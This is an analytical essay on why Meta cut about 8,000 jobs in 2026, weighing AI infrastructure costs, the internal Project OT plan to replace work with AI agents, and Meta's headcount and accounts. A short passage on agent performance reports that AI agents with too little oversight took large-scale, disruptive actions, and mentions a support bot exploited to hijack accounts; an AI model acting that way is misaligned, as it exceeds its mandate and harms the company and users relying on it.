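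The best reply is that this explanation doesn't depend on what AI can do. A data center costs the same however capable the models running in it are. People who hear that AI caused the layoffs will probably conclude that AI can now do the work, which may be false.

The difference also affects whether laid-off workers need retraining. As Quartz pointed out, retraining makes sense for people whose tasks a machine has taken over, but when a company has cut jobs only to spend the money elsewhere, the work may still need doing. A recruiter whom Meta laid off to pay for chips may be just as useful to a hospital or a bank, and Meta might want recruiters again once it finishes building its AI infrastructure.

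The spending view can reasonably be summarized as saying that AI did not take over the work of the people laid off. It does not support the claim that AI was not the cause, because it attributes the cuts to the cost of AI. It is a good reason to be precise about how AI caused the layoffs, but not to deny that it did.

Spending on AI is also hard to separate from replacing people with it, because a company may buy computing power partly for its own staff to use. Li told investors that compute was becoming more important to how Meta itself worked, as employees began "managing agents" that could run experiments, carry out tasks and build products. If Meta cuts an engineer and spends the salary on chips that run coding agents, it has moved money from payroll to infrastructure, but it also hopes the agents will do some of the engineer's work. Li put more emphasis on the computing power needed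 for products that billions of people would use, and she did not say how much was for internal use. The more of it Meta's own agents use, the closer the spending view comes to the view that Meta cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work.

Tom's Hardware's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs to pay for AI* (2026) raised a different objection, that trading staff for compute may be a bad bargain. It cited Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, who had said compute already cost more than the employees on his team. But Catanzaro runs a deep-learning research team, which probably needs far more computing power per person than most of Meta's departments. The comparison also matters less if, as the spending view holds, Meta was buying chips mostly for purposes other than doing the work of the people it laid off.

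### Whether Meta had to cut jobs

Zuckerberg said Meta needed to shrink, but the company was not short of money. Its first-quarter revenue rose 33% from a year earlier, and its net income was $26.8 billion. Tom's Hardware wrote that these results undercut any suggestion that the layoffs were financially necessary. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* (2026) similarly described the company as "choosing to spend the money on machines."

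Meta's profit included a tax benefit of $8.03 billion, but net income would have been $18.7 billion even without it. Meta also had $81.2 billion in cash and securities, against $58.7 billion of debt. It could have kept paying the 8,000 employees for some time.

Meta could also have looked for savings elsewhere. Reality Labs had an operating loss of $4.03 billion in the same quarter, according to Fortune (2026), although Meta had already cut about a tenth of the division's staff. The Next Web reported that Meta had also granted its six top executives stock options worth up to $921 million each, hours before news of the layoffs broke. The options are awkward for a company cutting staff, but canceling them would have freed little cash for data centers. They were tied to Meta reaching a market value of $9 trillion by 2031, and options give executives the right to buy shares rather than a cash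 salary.

The best defense of Zuckerberg's wording is that a rich company can still have a tight budget if its managers have promised investors certain results. On April 29, Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending by $10 billion, mostly because components such as memory chips had become more expensive. It left its forecast for total expenses unchanged and still expected a higher operating profit than in 2025. The higher the operating costs and depreciation of its data centers, the less Meta could spend on salaries and still meet these forecasts. Investors were already nervous about the capital spending, and The Next Web reported that Meta's shares fell 9% after the company raised that forecast.

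Meta's managers made both the promises and the plans to build, so the cuts were a choice. This is consistent with the spending view, because a company can cut jobs to pay for construction even if it could have borrowed the money.

AI spending is an incomplete explanation for Meta's cuts. The cost of data centers can explain why Meta wanted to save money, but not why it chose to save so much of it by cutting jobs, or why it thought it could manage without a tenth of its staff. Perhaps it had more people than it needed, expected AI to make up the difference, or was willing to get less done. Spending would be the whole explanation only in the last case. In the first, overstaffing would also be a cause, and in the second, so would the expectation that AI would do some of the work.

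Another decision does suggest that Meta was trying to spend less on employees in general. The Miami Herald, citing Wired, reported that in February Meta had reduced the stock portion of employees' raises by 5%, after a 10% reduction the year before. Needing money for AI would give Meta a reason to pay employees less, while replacing some of them with AI would not in itself be a reason to pay the others less.

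### Whether Zuckerberg had a reason to say this

Zuckerberg's listeners had good reason to fear AI. That month, Meta had begun installing the tracking software on US employees' computers to train AI agents. Paul reported that the software and the company's silence about the layoffs had outraged employees, some of whom had criticized Zuckerberg and other leaders on Meta's internal message forum. Some feared they were training their own replacements, and more than 1,000 people at the company later signed a petition against the program, according to Common Dreams (2026).

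Meta needed these employees to cooperate. In a leaked recording from the April 30 meeting, which Common Dreams quoted, Zuckerberg said that AI models learned from "watching really smart people do things." He thought Meta's models would learn coding faster than those of competitors with fewer strong engineers. He blamed the layoffs on the cost of data centers. If he had told the same people that AI's efficiency was the reason, they would have had an obvious motive to stop using the tools and resist the tracking.

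He had also been more enthusiastic elsewhere about AI's effect on productivity. The Next Web noted his public claims that output per engineer had risen 30% since early 2025, and that the heaviest users of AI tools had improved by 80% in a year. It suggested that these gains were still too small to affect staffing, that he was choosing his words more carefully for employees than for investors, or both.

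Still, Zuckerberg is unlikely to have invented the spending explanation to calm his staff. Employees would find little comfort in hearing that their jobs were being cut to pay for computers, particularly when the computer budget keeps growing. Meta had also given much the same explanation to other audiences. Gale's memo referred to offsetting investments a week before the town hall, and Li repeated the point to investors, who might have preferred to hear that AI was already making employees unnecessary. A company can also face legal trouble for misleading investors.

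His denials deserve less trust. He made them to employees, the people he most needed to reassure, and his later remarks fit badly with the claim that the cuts had nothing to do with the reorganization. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, a Reuters report on another town hall, held on July 2, described the layoffs as part of a restructuring meant both to fund AI infrastructure and to benefit from efficiency gains from AI-assisted work. Zuckerberg told employees at that meeting that executives had been "super optimistic" about AI coding tools when they began planning the restructuring in January and February.

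## The view that replacing work with AI was part of Meta's plan

Meta's executives may have cut jobs because they expected AI to take over some of the work soon, even if skeptics are right about how little it could do in April. Until the summer, the evidence for this was a few public remarks and some leaks. On August 26, Reuters published an investigation that drew on Meta's internal documents, and Meta confirmed much of it.

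### Signs before the announcement

In January, Zuckerberg said he was starting to see projects that had once needed big teams "accomplished by a single very talented person." Paul, Horwitz and Seetharaman quoted the remark in Reuters on March 13, when they revealed that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of the company. Three people familiar with the plans said Meta wanted to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure and prepare for the greater efficiency it expected from workers who used AI.

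The first purpose is to free up money for other spending, and the second is to prepare for AI to replace some work, as Meta expected. Reuters' sources described both as parts of one plan almost six weeks before Gale's memo, and so before the dispute over what she meant by "other investments." Paul and colleagues did not report which purpose mattered more to Meta, and perhaps its executives had never had to decide.

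Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the article "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches," which was not quite a denial. About ten weeks later, Meta laid off a tenth of its staff.

Meta was by then trying out smaller teams. The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity* described a pilot program in Reality Labs that reorganized about 1,000 developer-tools employees into small mixed teams. An engineer on one of these teams might also do design work, and employees received titles such as "AI Builder" and "AI Pod Lead." When reporters asked about the pilot, Meta pointed them to Zuckerberg's January comments about large teams.

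### How Project OT began

Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised Project OT in January at their annual retreat at his compound in Hawaii. According to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, they imagined a company in which AI did much of the daily work of thousands of employees, while smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people supervised it. Reuters based this description on an internal planning document and three people familiar with the project. According to the extract in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*, the whole investigation drew on scores of documents, posts and recordings and on conversations with more than 20 people.

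Some of the ideas went back to 2025, when Alex Schultz, Meta's chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, its head of product, visited Asia and admired how startups there organized themselves around AI. Gleit told Reuters that practices in Meta's Singapore office had also inspired some teams in California and New York, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*.

Meta had also run a small trial that year. TechSpot reported that Ime Archibong, a product executive, set up five pods, each with two or three engineers and a designer who worked with AI tools. They had to build prototypes in four-week sprints instead of the usual six-month plans. Archibong argued that AI would let them explore more ideas at lower cost, which is a case for working faster but doesn't imply that Meta needed fewer people.

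An internal post called the AI-Native Playbook later set out a structure for much more of the company. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* described a plan in which pods of three to five people would replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would share the title "builder." Each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people, and layers of middle management would disappear. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

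A company can make its teams smaller without employing fewer people. A unit with four teams of 15 could divide the same 60 people into 15 pods of four, which would put only some of the managers' jobs at risk. The pods alone are therefore weak evidence of a plan to replace people. Stronger evidence comes from the planning document, which described AI taking over the work, and from the scenarios that executives prepared for cutting staff.

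### How large the cuts might have been

Two of Reuters' sources said executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Meta would move some of the employees to new units and lay off the rest. It would also close open positions and push out people it considered poor performers. Internal documents divided the restructuring into two waves, in May and November.

The 60% figure is not a share of Meta's workforce. Reuters found another document in which a human resources executive projected that the layoffs would be at least as big as those of 2022 and 2023, when Meta cut around 25% of its staff. A quarter of the workforce at the end of 2025 was nearly 20,000 people. Meta laid off about 8,000 in May, less than half the number projected.

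Gergely Orosz, who writes a software engineering newsletter, said in *The Pulse* that he suspected Meta of planning to lay off 30–40% of the company, but he cited no document for the figure. Meta told Reuters that it canceled the second wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs. If so, nobody, including the executive who made the projection, can know how large it would have been.

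On the night of May 19, Zuckerberg met senior executives and halted planning for layoffs in November. Meta went ahead with the May layoffs the next day. Zuckerberg then told the remaining employees in a memo that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year."

### What Meta confirmed and what it disputed

Meta acknowledged that Project OT existed, that it had two waves and that its most drastic scenarios would have cut some teams by up to 60%. It described the project as a year-long effort to reduce costs, redesign teams and move people to priorities such as producing training data for its AI models. Meta said that the project had left out several major units and that the company had never intended to cut 60% of its total workforce. It also said that the scenarios had always included moving people to other jobs instead of laying them off. Meta said it had not carried out every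 scenario and "it was never assumed we would."

These are fair corrections to some of the headlines. Executives often study options that they later reject, and a team can shrink by 60% without 60% of its members losing their jobs. In May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people and moved about 7,000 others. In the same proportions, if a team of 100 lost 60 people, about 32 would lose their jobs and 28 would move.

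But Meta's reply does not mean the whole project was an exercise, because Meta carried out the first wave and was still planning the second until the night before. Moving people elsewhere is also compatible with replacing their work, since AI can take over an engineer's old tasks while the engineer takes a new job in another unit.

When Meta described the project in August, it emphasized costs more than AI agents doing people's jobs. But by then it was already advertising that it was "betting on people." The planning document is better evidence of what executives intended, because they didn't need to reassure the public in it.

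Money was still part of the plan. Meta had created a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent," including hypothetical "10X Performers," and people familiar with the planning told Reuters that some of the savings from job cuts would pay for large compensation packages for top AI engineers. Project OT is therefore consistent with the view that Meta was moving money around, but it shows that Meta was also planning for AI to take over work, and that the same executives were in charge of both.

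### The 7,000 people who moved

The figure of 7,000 reassignments comes partly from an unnamed person whom Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) quoted on the day of the layoffs. The person said Meta was moving these employees to teams working on AI projects. Meta's spokesperson would not say which teams were growing or shrinking, but the company later confirmed that it had moved thousands of employees.

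Some of them went to a new unit called Applied AI. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reported that the unit had 6,500 people and that Meta had drafted elite engineers into it to label data. Others wrote software puzzles for AI models to learn from. Many of these engineers complained in internal posts that the work was rote. Even Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer overseeing the AI overhaul, called the reorganization "atrocious." Meta later let some of the engineers return to their old teams.

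Meta transferred nearly as many of the affected employees as it dismissed, which supports its claim that it did not simply want to get rid of people. Over-hiring alone does not easily explain the transfers, because a company that only had too many engineers would not need to find new work for thousands of them, especially work they find dull.

The transfers fit much better with the view that Meta expected AI to replace work. Engineers who write programming problems for a model are helping to build a system that may later do that kind of programming. Meta could also use the improved models in public products, so the transfers don't prove that it meant to replace its own staff. But many employees concluded that it did, as they had about the tracking software.

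The old teams lost these people whether or not AI was ready to do their work. By the end of May, transfers and layoffs together had cut headcount in some engineering units by as much as 30%. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) argued that Meta's leaders had wrecked within weeks an engineering culture that had worked well for two decades. He had been covering the forced move to data labeling since before the layoffs.

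### How well the agents performed

Early in June, Bosworth gave employees two figures on how much software Meta was producing. Reuters found two more, on technical failures, in other internal posts. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, put all four together:

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | up 220% |
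| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | up 36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | up 40% |
| Time employees spent dealing with those incidents | up 70% |

Code changes had more than tripled, while the number of new or improved features had risen by only 36%. Much of the new code may still have been useful, because engineers can make internal software cheaper to run or easier to maintain without users noticing. But Meta's executives had hoped that agents would help the company build products much faster, and the increase in features was disappointing by that standard.

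The incidents grew in number and took longer to fix. If they rose by 40% and the time spent on them rose by 70%, the average incident took about a fifth longer. Infrastructure teams had warned of "reliability warning signs" as early as March. In April, another internal post described AI agents without enough oversight taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute."

Meta declined to comment on the internal figures. Given the warnings, agents probably caused some of the incidents, but nobody has published how many. The reorganization may have caused others. Orosz reported that some of the transferred engineers knew critical systems well and that their teams struggled without them. Software teams also need people who can respond to a failure at any hour, and Orosz puts the minimum for a healthy on-call rota at six engineers, which is more than a pod has.

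The best-known failure involved a different use of AI. In June, hackers exploited Meta's new customer support bot to get into prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. That shows little about whether agents could do the work of Meta's engineers.

At the town hall on July 2, Zuckerberg said that progress with agents over at least the past four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected." That period began by about the beginning of March, before Meta announced the layoffs. He said he still expected the technology to bring more benefits within three to six months.

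### What the figures can show about lost jobs

The figures are strong evidence that agents were not already doing the work of the 8,000 people Meta laid off. If they had been, executives would have had less reason to be disappointed. Skeptics who doubted AI's abilities in the spring can fairly cite Meta's own data.

The same data can't show that AI had nothing to do with the layoffs. Executives made their plans in January and February based on what they expected, and a forecast can lead to layoffs even if it turns out to be wrong. Zuckerberg's admission that the agents' progress disappointed him supports the view that Meta expected AI to replace work, since he would hardly have been disappointed if he had not been counting on that progress.

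The results fell far short of the most drastic scenarios. If a team lost 60% of its members, each remaining person would have to produce 150% more to keep the team's output steady. If the same number of people had produced 36% more features because of AI, a rough calculation suggests that Meta could have kept its output steady with about 26% fewer people. That is far below 60%, but well above the 10% that Meta cut in May.

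The calculation shows that tools too weak to justify Project OT's most drastic scenarios could still have justified a smaller cut. It doesn't show that AI made 10% of Meta's staff unnecessary. Features vary in size, the gain may have had other causes, and somebody had to deal with the extra incidents. The figures also cover only software, while Meta also laid off recruiters and salespeople. And a company may prefer building more features to employing fewer engineers, as Li told investors Meta was inclined to do.

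Company-wide totals can't show whether an AI agent, an overworked colleague or nobody now does a laid-off employee's job. A better test would compare teams that lost people with similar teams that didn't, and record which tasks agents took over and whether anyone did the rest. Nobody has published such a comparison.

The Next Web reported that 26 employees had sued Meta, claiming its AI systems had targeted workers on medical leave for layoffs. Meta told Reuters that people, not AI, made decisions about performance ratings and promotions, but its statement did not mention layoffs. Even if the employees win, their case would show only that software helped choose whom to lay off, not that it took over their work.

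### Cutting staff to make the others use AI

The "useful tool" view that Riemer and Peter preferred in April now looks perceptive. On that view, executives cut jobs first to pressure the remaining employees to find ways to use AI to make up for the lost staff.

Suppose a team of 15 loses three people and keeps all its deadlines. The other 12 could work longer hours, drop some tasks or hand some to an AI tool. If they hand over enough, the company will become more productive after the cut. In that case, AI had not yet replaced the three people when they left, but it was not an excuse either, because the company would not have tried this without believing that AI could take on some of the work.

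Several details of Project OT fit this account. Meta gave its units a target structure, but the practical arrangements were vague. One employee Meta chose to run a pod complained of getting no manager training or access to managers' tools. Gleit said many of the ideas had come from employees rather than from the top, and Meta said teams had tested different ways of working.

The account fits less well with the planning document. Executives who planned for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of people had a fairly definite idea of what it would do. They may have been confident of that result without knowing exactly how to reach it, in which case the pressure would have been a way to bring about the replacement they expected. Reuters did not report any document in which executives said that this was the purpose of the layoffs, so it remains an interpretation.

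It is also unclear why Meta was in such a hurry when it had record profits. Orosz had a hunch that Zuckerberg was afraid a startup could work faster than Meta and outdo it, as Facebook had once outdone Myspace. If so, small teams would have appealed to him even if they saved no money. This is speculation, but it would explain why he wanted to change the company within a year instead of letting it shrink as people left.

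### Whether the plan contradicts Zuckerberg's denial

On April 30, Zuckerberg denied that the cuts had anything to do with Meta's "AI native" reorganization. His denial is hard to reconcile with documents in which the May layoffs were the first wave of Project OT. One possible explanation is that he misled his staff.

Zuckerberg had reasons to deny it, since he needed employees' help to train the agents. Meta had been guarded about the subject before. After the March leak, executives told senior managers to prepare people for roles that would "evolve" because of AI, and mostly avoided discussing the layoffs with ordinary employees. At the time of Zuckerberg's denial, Meta was still planning another round of cuts for November.

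A more charitable explanation is that the two waves had different purposes. Meta may have needed the May layoffs to control costs and planned the November ones for a time when agents could do more of the work. In that case, Zuckerberg could have been telling the truth about the May layoffs. He had said only that AI tools were not driving the layoffs at that point, and he had declined to rule out further cuts.

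Meta's actions on May 19 and 20 fit this explanation. By then, internal data suggested that the agents were not delivering the expected gains. If both waves had depended entirely on the agents, Meta would have had reason to cancel both, but it canceled only the second. If Meta still needed to cut its budget, that would explain why it kept the first.

But Meta had told its staff the date almost four weeks earlier, and the layoffs were only hours away. Zuckerberg may have thought it too late to stop them, or not wanted to give up the savings. Canceling plans for November was far easier, since Meta had not yet worked out whose jobs it would cut.

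Assigning one reason to each wave also conflicts with the March report, in which Reuters' sources gave both reasons for the layoffs as a whole. Even if the May layoffs were entirely about money, they were still part of the reorganization. The charitable explanation is consistent with what Zuckerberg said about AI tools, but not with the claim that the cuts and the reorganization were unrelated, at least as Reuters paraphrased it.

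Most likely, the May layoffs were meant both to cut costs and to replace work with AI, and Zuckerberg told employees the reason they would find less threatening. He may have been sincere when he said costs were the more urgent reason. But employees who took him to mean that Meta had no plans for AI to do their work were mistaken, and he could have corrected them.

### Why Meta canceled the second wave

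Reuters could not determine why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By May 19, employees were in open revolt, the data on agents was disappointing, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its AI spending.

Some accounts of the investigation are more definite about why Meta abandoned the plan. The summary of *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) attributes the decision to AI that "wasn't good enough." The Next Web likewise wrote that Meta had abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not deliver, but noted later in the article that Reuters had not established the reason.

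The employee revolt could have been enough by itself to make Meta cancel the cuts. Favorable answers in the company's half-yearly staff survey fell from 74% to 55%, and employees were organizing to defend their interests. In his memo after the layoffs, Zuckerberg said Meta needed to give people more stability. The company later paused the tracking program and improved office perks. These responses suggest Meta was worried about morale, but they don't rule out that it also had technical reasons.

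Meta could revive the plan with better agents if the main problem was the agents' performance, but if it was anger among employees, Meta might hesitate to try again even with much better technology. Reuters also could not determine Meta's current plans for further restructuring.

The internal figures from the spring are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because they describe the tools Meta was using before early June and developers have released much stronger models since. Meta released its own new model in July, trained partly on data from the Applied AI unit. The three to six months in which Zuckerberg expected more benefits run from early October to early January. His assurance about company-wide layoffs covers only 2026 and does not rule out cuts to particular teams. In an essay published after the layoffs, he predicted an abundance of jobs in the economy but also wrote that "company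 sizes may shrink."

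## What Meta's headcount and accounts show

Project OT shows that Meta expected AI to take over some of its employees' work. But Meta could also have had too many employees or too little money, and its filings provide evidence on both.

### Whether Meta was still overstaffed from the pandemic

The table uses figures from Meta's annual reports and, for 2026, its second-quarter results. Revenue per employee is the year's revenue divided by the number of employees at year-end. The June 2026 figure uses revenue from the previous 12 months.

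| End of | Employees | Revenue | Revenue per employee | Main layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44,942 | $70.7 billion | $1.57 million | |
| 2020 | 58,604 | $86.0 billion | $1.47 million | |
| 2021 | 71,970 | $117.9 billion | $1.64 million | |
| 2022 | 86,482 | $116.6 billion | $1.35 million | about 11,000 in November |
| 2023 | 67,317 | $134.9 billion | $2.00 million | about 10,000 |
| 2024 | 74,067 | $164.5 billion | $2.22 million | |
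| 2025 | 78,865 | $201.0 billion | $2.55 million | about 3,600 in February |
| June 2026 | 75,472 | $228.2 billion | $3.02 million | about 8,000 in May |

Meta over-hired during the pandemic. Its workforce almost doubled in three years, and in 2022 it grew by 20% while revenue fell slightly. Meta then corrected this by cutting 21,000 jobs in two rounds of layoffs. More than half of those cuts came in November 2022, although the Miami Herald places them all in 2023. When Meta announced the second round in March 2023, it also closed about 5,000 vacancies, much as it closed 6,000 in 2026.

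By the end of 2023, Meta had 50% more employees than in 2019 and 91% more revenue. It kept hiring, which suggests it did not think it was still overstaffed. Fortune (2024) reported that headcount had grown 9% in a year, to more than 72,000, even as Zuckerberg stressed cost discipline. The February 2025 layoffs did not interrupt the growth, because Meta was dismissing people it rated as poor performers and planned to refill their jobs. That autumn, Meta cut about 600 roles in its AI division, but its total headcount was 8% higher than a year earlier, according to Condia's *Meta's $51B Q3 report signals major talent restructure ahead* (2025).

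A skeptic who blames pandemic hiring for the May 2026 layoffs has to believe that a surplus of staff survived 21,000 job cuts and that Meta then added 11,500 people on top of it. That is possible, since Meta could have had too many recruiters and too few machine-learning engineers, and total headcount would not show this. But such a mismatch has more to do with the work Meta wanted done in 2026 than with how many people it hired in 2021.

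Meta wrote that its June headcount still included approximately 8,000 employees affected by the May layoffs, most of whom would no longer be counted by the end of September. Without those 8,000, Meta had about 67,500 people, almost exactly as many as at the end of 2023. The layoffs and other departures had undone two years of headcount growth, during which annual revenue had risen by more than $90 billion.

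That makes hiring in 2024 and 2025 a more plausible cause of the cuts than pandemic hiring. The headcount total does not separate employees by hiring date, so it cannot show whether Meta laid off the people it recruited in those years. The later hiring was not necessarily a mistake, because demand for Meta's advertising was strong. Revenue grew 49% from 2023 to 2025, while headcount grew 17%.

Revenue is an imperfect guide to how many people Meta needs, though. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more per ad on average. Charging more per ad doesn't require more staff. Someone who thinks, as Andreessen does, that every large company is heavily overstaffed can accept every number in the table and still argue that Meta had too many employees, even as it earned more per employee.

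The 6,000 vacancies are harder to explain, because Meta had intended to fill them. Shortly before the layoffs, its managers were still planning for a company of well over 80,000 people. Companies that believe they have too many employees don't usually advertise for thousands more. Either Meta decided within a few months that it wanted to be smaller, or it wanted different employees. First-quarter revenue rose 33%, so weak demand can't be the reason for either.

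### Later hiring and Reality Labs

Some of the later hiring was for AI. Meta said it hired in the third quarter of 2025 for monetization, infrastructure, Reality Labs, its new Superintelligence Labs and regulatory compliance, according to VectorShift's summary of the results. That October, Li warned investors that expenses would grow much faster in 2026. She gave infrastructure as the main reason and employee pay as the second, because Meta would be paying a full year's wages to the people it had hired during 2025, "particularly AI talent" (quoted in HR Dive, 2025).

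About six months before the layoffs, Meta's finance chief named the cost of recent hires as a problem. A skeptic could call that over-hiring, though the hires she singled out were AI specialists.

Reality Labs, which makes Meta's virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, is the best example of a failed investment that might have forced cuts. It lost around $19 billion in 2025 on revenue of $2.2 billion. Riemer and Peter pointed to it in April, after Meta decided to close Horizon Worlds. The annual loss is about six times what Meta could expect to save by cutting 8,000 jobs.

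The timing fits less well. Reality Labs lost $8.65 billion in the first half of 2026, about the same as the $8.74 billion it lost in the first half of 2025. Meta had carried similar losses for several years while it was hiring, but the cost of everything else had changed. Meta seems to have tolerated the division's losses until it found something it would rather spend the money on. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta said in October it would move investment from Reality Labs to AI.

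The division was also too small to account for most of the May layoffs. It had about 15,000 employees in January, before Meta cut a tenth of them. If all 8,000 people laid off in May had worked there, Meta would have dismissed well over half of its remaining staff. But the division's loss rose from $4.03 billion in the first quarter to $4.62 billion in the second, although severance may explain part of the increase.

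### Who lost their jobs in May

Meta's results include how many people it laid off, but not what jobs they held. Ruhi's list of recruiting, sales, content operations and middle management is plausible but gives no numbers. Orosz's figure for engineering, a fall of up to 30% in some units, combines people Meta laid off with people it transferred. Rallies' *Meta Cuts Hundreds of Jobs in Reality Labs, Social Media and Recruiting* doesn't help because it describes a separate, much smaller round of layoffs.

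Meta's accounts provide weak evidence that many of the 8,000 people laid off were engineers, designers or product managers. Spending on research and development, which includes most engineers' pay, fell from $21.7 billion in the second quarter to $20.1 billion in the third, according to Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). The second-quarter figure was inflated by severance, but even if all $1.18 billion of severance had gone to people in research and development, about $0.4 billion of the decrease would remain. Marketing and sales costs fell by only $0.1 billion. However, research and development spending also includes computing costs and stock awards, which can change for other reasons.

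The missing breakdown by job and division limits every explanation of the cuts. If most of the 8,000 were recruiters, Meta's decision to close vacancies would explain much of the layoff. If most were programmers, it would be much more plausible that Meta was counting on coding agents. Layoffs concentrated in Reality Labs would point to a failed project.

### Whether headcount has stayed flat

In May 2026, the Washington Post argued that AI might be costing people their jobs by straining budgets rather than by saving labor. Slashdot's *What if Tech Company Layoffs Aren't All About AI?* quoted the article at length. The Post wrote that Amazon, Google and Meta together had roughly as many employees as during the hiring binge of 2022, and that the cost of technical workers and related expenses had often grown faster than sales.

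The claim about headcount is true of the three companies together but not of Meta. At the end of March, Meta (2026) had 77,986 employees, about 10% fewer than at the end of 2022. By the end of June, not counting the people it laid off in May, it had 22% fewer. Amazon employs around 1.5 million people, so if the Post's total includes Amazon's warehouse workers, removing all of Meta's employees would reduce it by only about 4%.

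The evidence for the claim about costs is much stronger for Meta. In the first quarter, the latest for which the Post could have had results, research and development spending rose 46% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 33%. In the second quarter, spending rose 67% and revenue 28%. Computing costs made up some of the increase in spending, so salaries don't account for all of it.

Meta's share-based compensation, the shares it gives employees as part of their pay, rose from $4.83 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $7.66 billion a year later, while the number of employees fell by 1%. Some of the increase may come from severance terms or from the options Meta granted its top executives, but Li had told investors to expect higher pay for AI talent. The Post concluded that large technology companies might be adjusting "to spend the same, or more, on different people and projects," which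 fairly describes Meta.

### How much money the layoffs save

Meta has not published an estimate of the savings. The median Meta employee received $388,200 in 2025, including stock, down from $417,400 the year before, according to Wired figures in the Miami Herald. By a simple estimate, 8,000 jobs at that rate cost about $3.1 billion a year.

The real figure could be higher, because the median leaves out payroll taxes, health insurance and office space, and a few very large salaries pull the average above it. It could also be lower, because recruiters and staff outside the United States probably earn less than the median and may have made up a large share of the people Meta laid off. A range of $300,000 to $500,000 per person allows for most of this uncertainty.

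| Cost per person | 8,000 layoffs | 6,000 open roles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| $388,200 | $3.1 billion | $2.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $7.0 billion |

Closing the open roles saves money compared with Meta's plans but does not reduce what it was already spending.

When Gale wrote her memo, Meta expected capital expenditures of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Six days later, it raised the range to $125 billion to $145 billion. It has since raised only the lower end, to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. Savings of $3.1 billion equal 2.1% to 2.5% of the April range, or about 4% with the open roles included.

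Even small changes in Meta's planned construction spending exceed the annual savings from cutting 8,000 jobs. The $10 billion that Meta added to its forecast on April 29 equals more than three years of those savings. According to the Miami Herald, Meta also took on $107 billion in new contractual commitments for cloud services and infrastructure in the first quarter. That equals about 34 years of savings. Even dismissing the entire staff would not pay for Meta's data centers, since all 78,000 people who worked there in March cost about $30 billion a year at the median rate.

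### What severance does to the first year

Meta spent $1.18 billion on severance, equal to about four and a half months of savings from the cuts. Most of the 8,000 laid-off employees stayed on the payroll for some time after May 20. If they left it at the end of July on average, Meta avoids five months of their pay in 2026, worth $1.3 billion, which is barely more than the severance. If the severance figure already includes their pay from May 20 onward, Meta saves about $0.7 billion in 2026 after severance.

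Either amount is tiny compared with the $162 billion to $169 billion that Meta expected to spend in total, which weakens the idea that Meta laid people off to maintain its 2026 profit forecast. Closing the vacancies may have helped profit as much as the layoffs did. Leaving the 6,000 jobs empty saved about $0.8 billion in 2026, with no severance to pay, if Meta would otherwise have filled them at a steady pace between May and December.

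A company that needed savings in 2026 could therefore have frozen hiring and waited for people to leave. Meta's headcount fell by about 2,500 between March and June, even though the count still included the 8,000 laid-off employees. At that pace, Meta would have shrunk by a tenth in less than a year without another large layoff. The layoffs make more financial sense as preparation for 2027 and later, when severance will no longer reduce the savings and depreciation will be much higher. They also make sense if Meta wanted to choose who left, which it can't do when people resign.

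### Why a small saving can still matter

Once severance is paid, a $3.1 billion payroll cut raises annual operating profit by the full amount, while spending on servers reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. Comparing payroll with capital spending therefore understates how much the layoffs help profit.

At the start of 2025, Meta set the expected life of most of its servers at five and a half years. With equal charges each year, a server that costs $5.50 reduces annual profit by $1. Cutting $1 from the annual payroll therefore makes up for the depreciation on $5.50 of servers:

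$3.1 billion × 5.5 = about $17 billion

By this measure, the layoffs offset the depreciation on about $17 billion of servers, roughly an eighth of the 2026 capital budget. With the open roles included, the figure is about $30 billion, or more than a fifth of the budget. These amounts would be lower if the calculation included electricity and maintenance. Buildings last much longer than servers, so the same savings would offset the depreciation on more construction.

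The savings from the 2026 layoffs can offset the depreciation on only one year's server purchases. If Meta buys as much again in 2027, the depreciation on the new servers will add to that on the old ones. To keep pace through payroll alone, Meta would have to make similar cuts every year.

Meta's second-quarter accounts show the same contrast. The layoffs had not yet saved much by then, but they should eventually save about $0.78 billion a quarter at the median rate:

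| Second quarter of 2026 | Amount | Quarterly savings as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $31.08 billion | 2.5% |
| Operating profit | $18.78 billion | 4% |
| Increase in total costs from a year earlier | $14.95 billion | 5% |
| Depreciation and amortization | $6.36 billion | 12% |
| Increase in depreciation and amortization from a year earlier | $2.01 billion | 39% |
| Free cash flow | $0.78 billion | 99% |

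The savings are far too small to stop Meta's costs from rising, but they could cover more than a third of a year's increase in depreciation. They also equal the entire free cash flow for the quarter, though this comparison exaggerates their size because free cash flow was unusually close to zero.

The layoffs also save less cash than the table implies, because much of a Meta employee's pay is in shares, which reduce profit but don't use up cash in the same way as a salary. Meta does pay cash to cover tax on employees' shares, which came to $4.28 billion in the second quarter.

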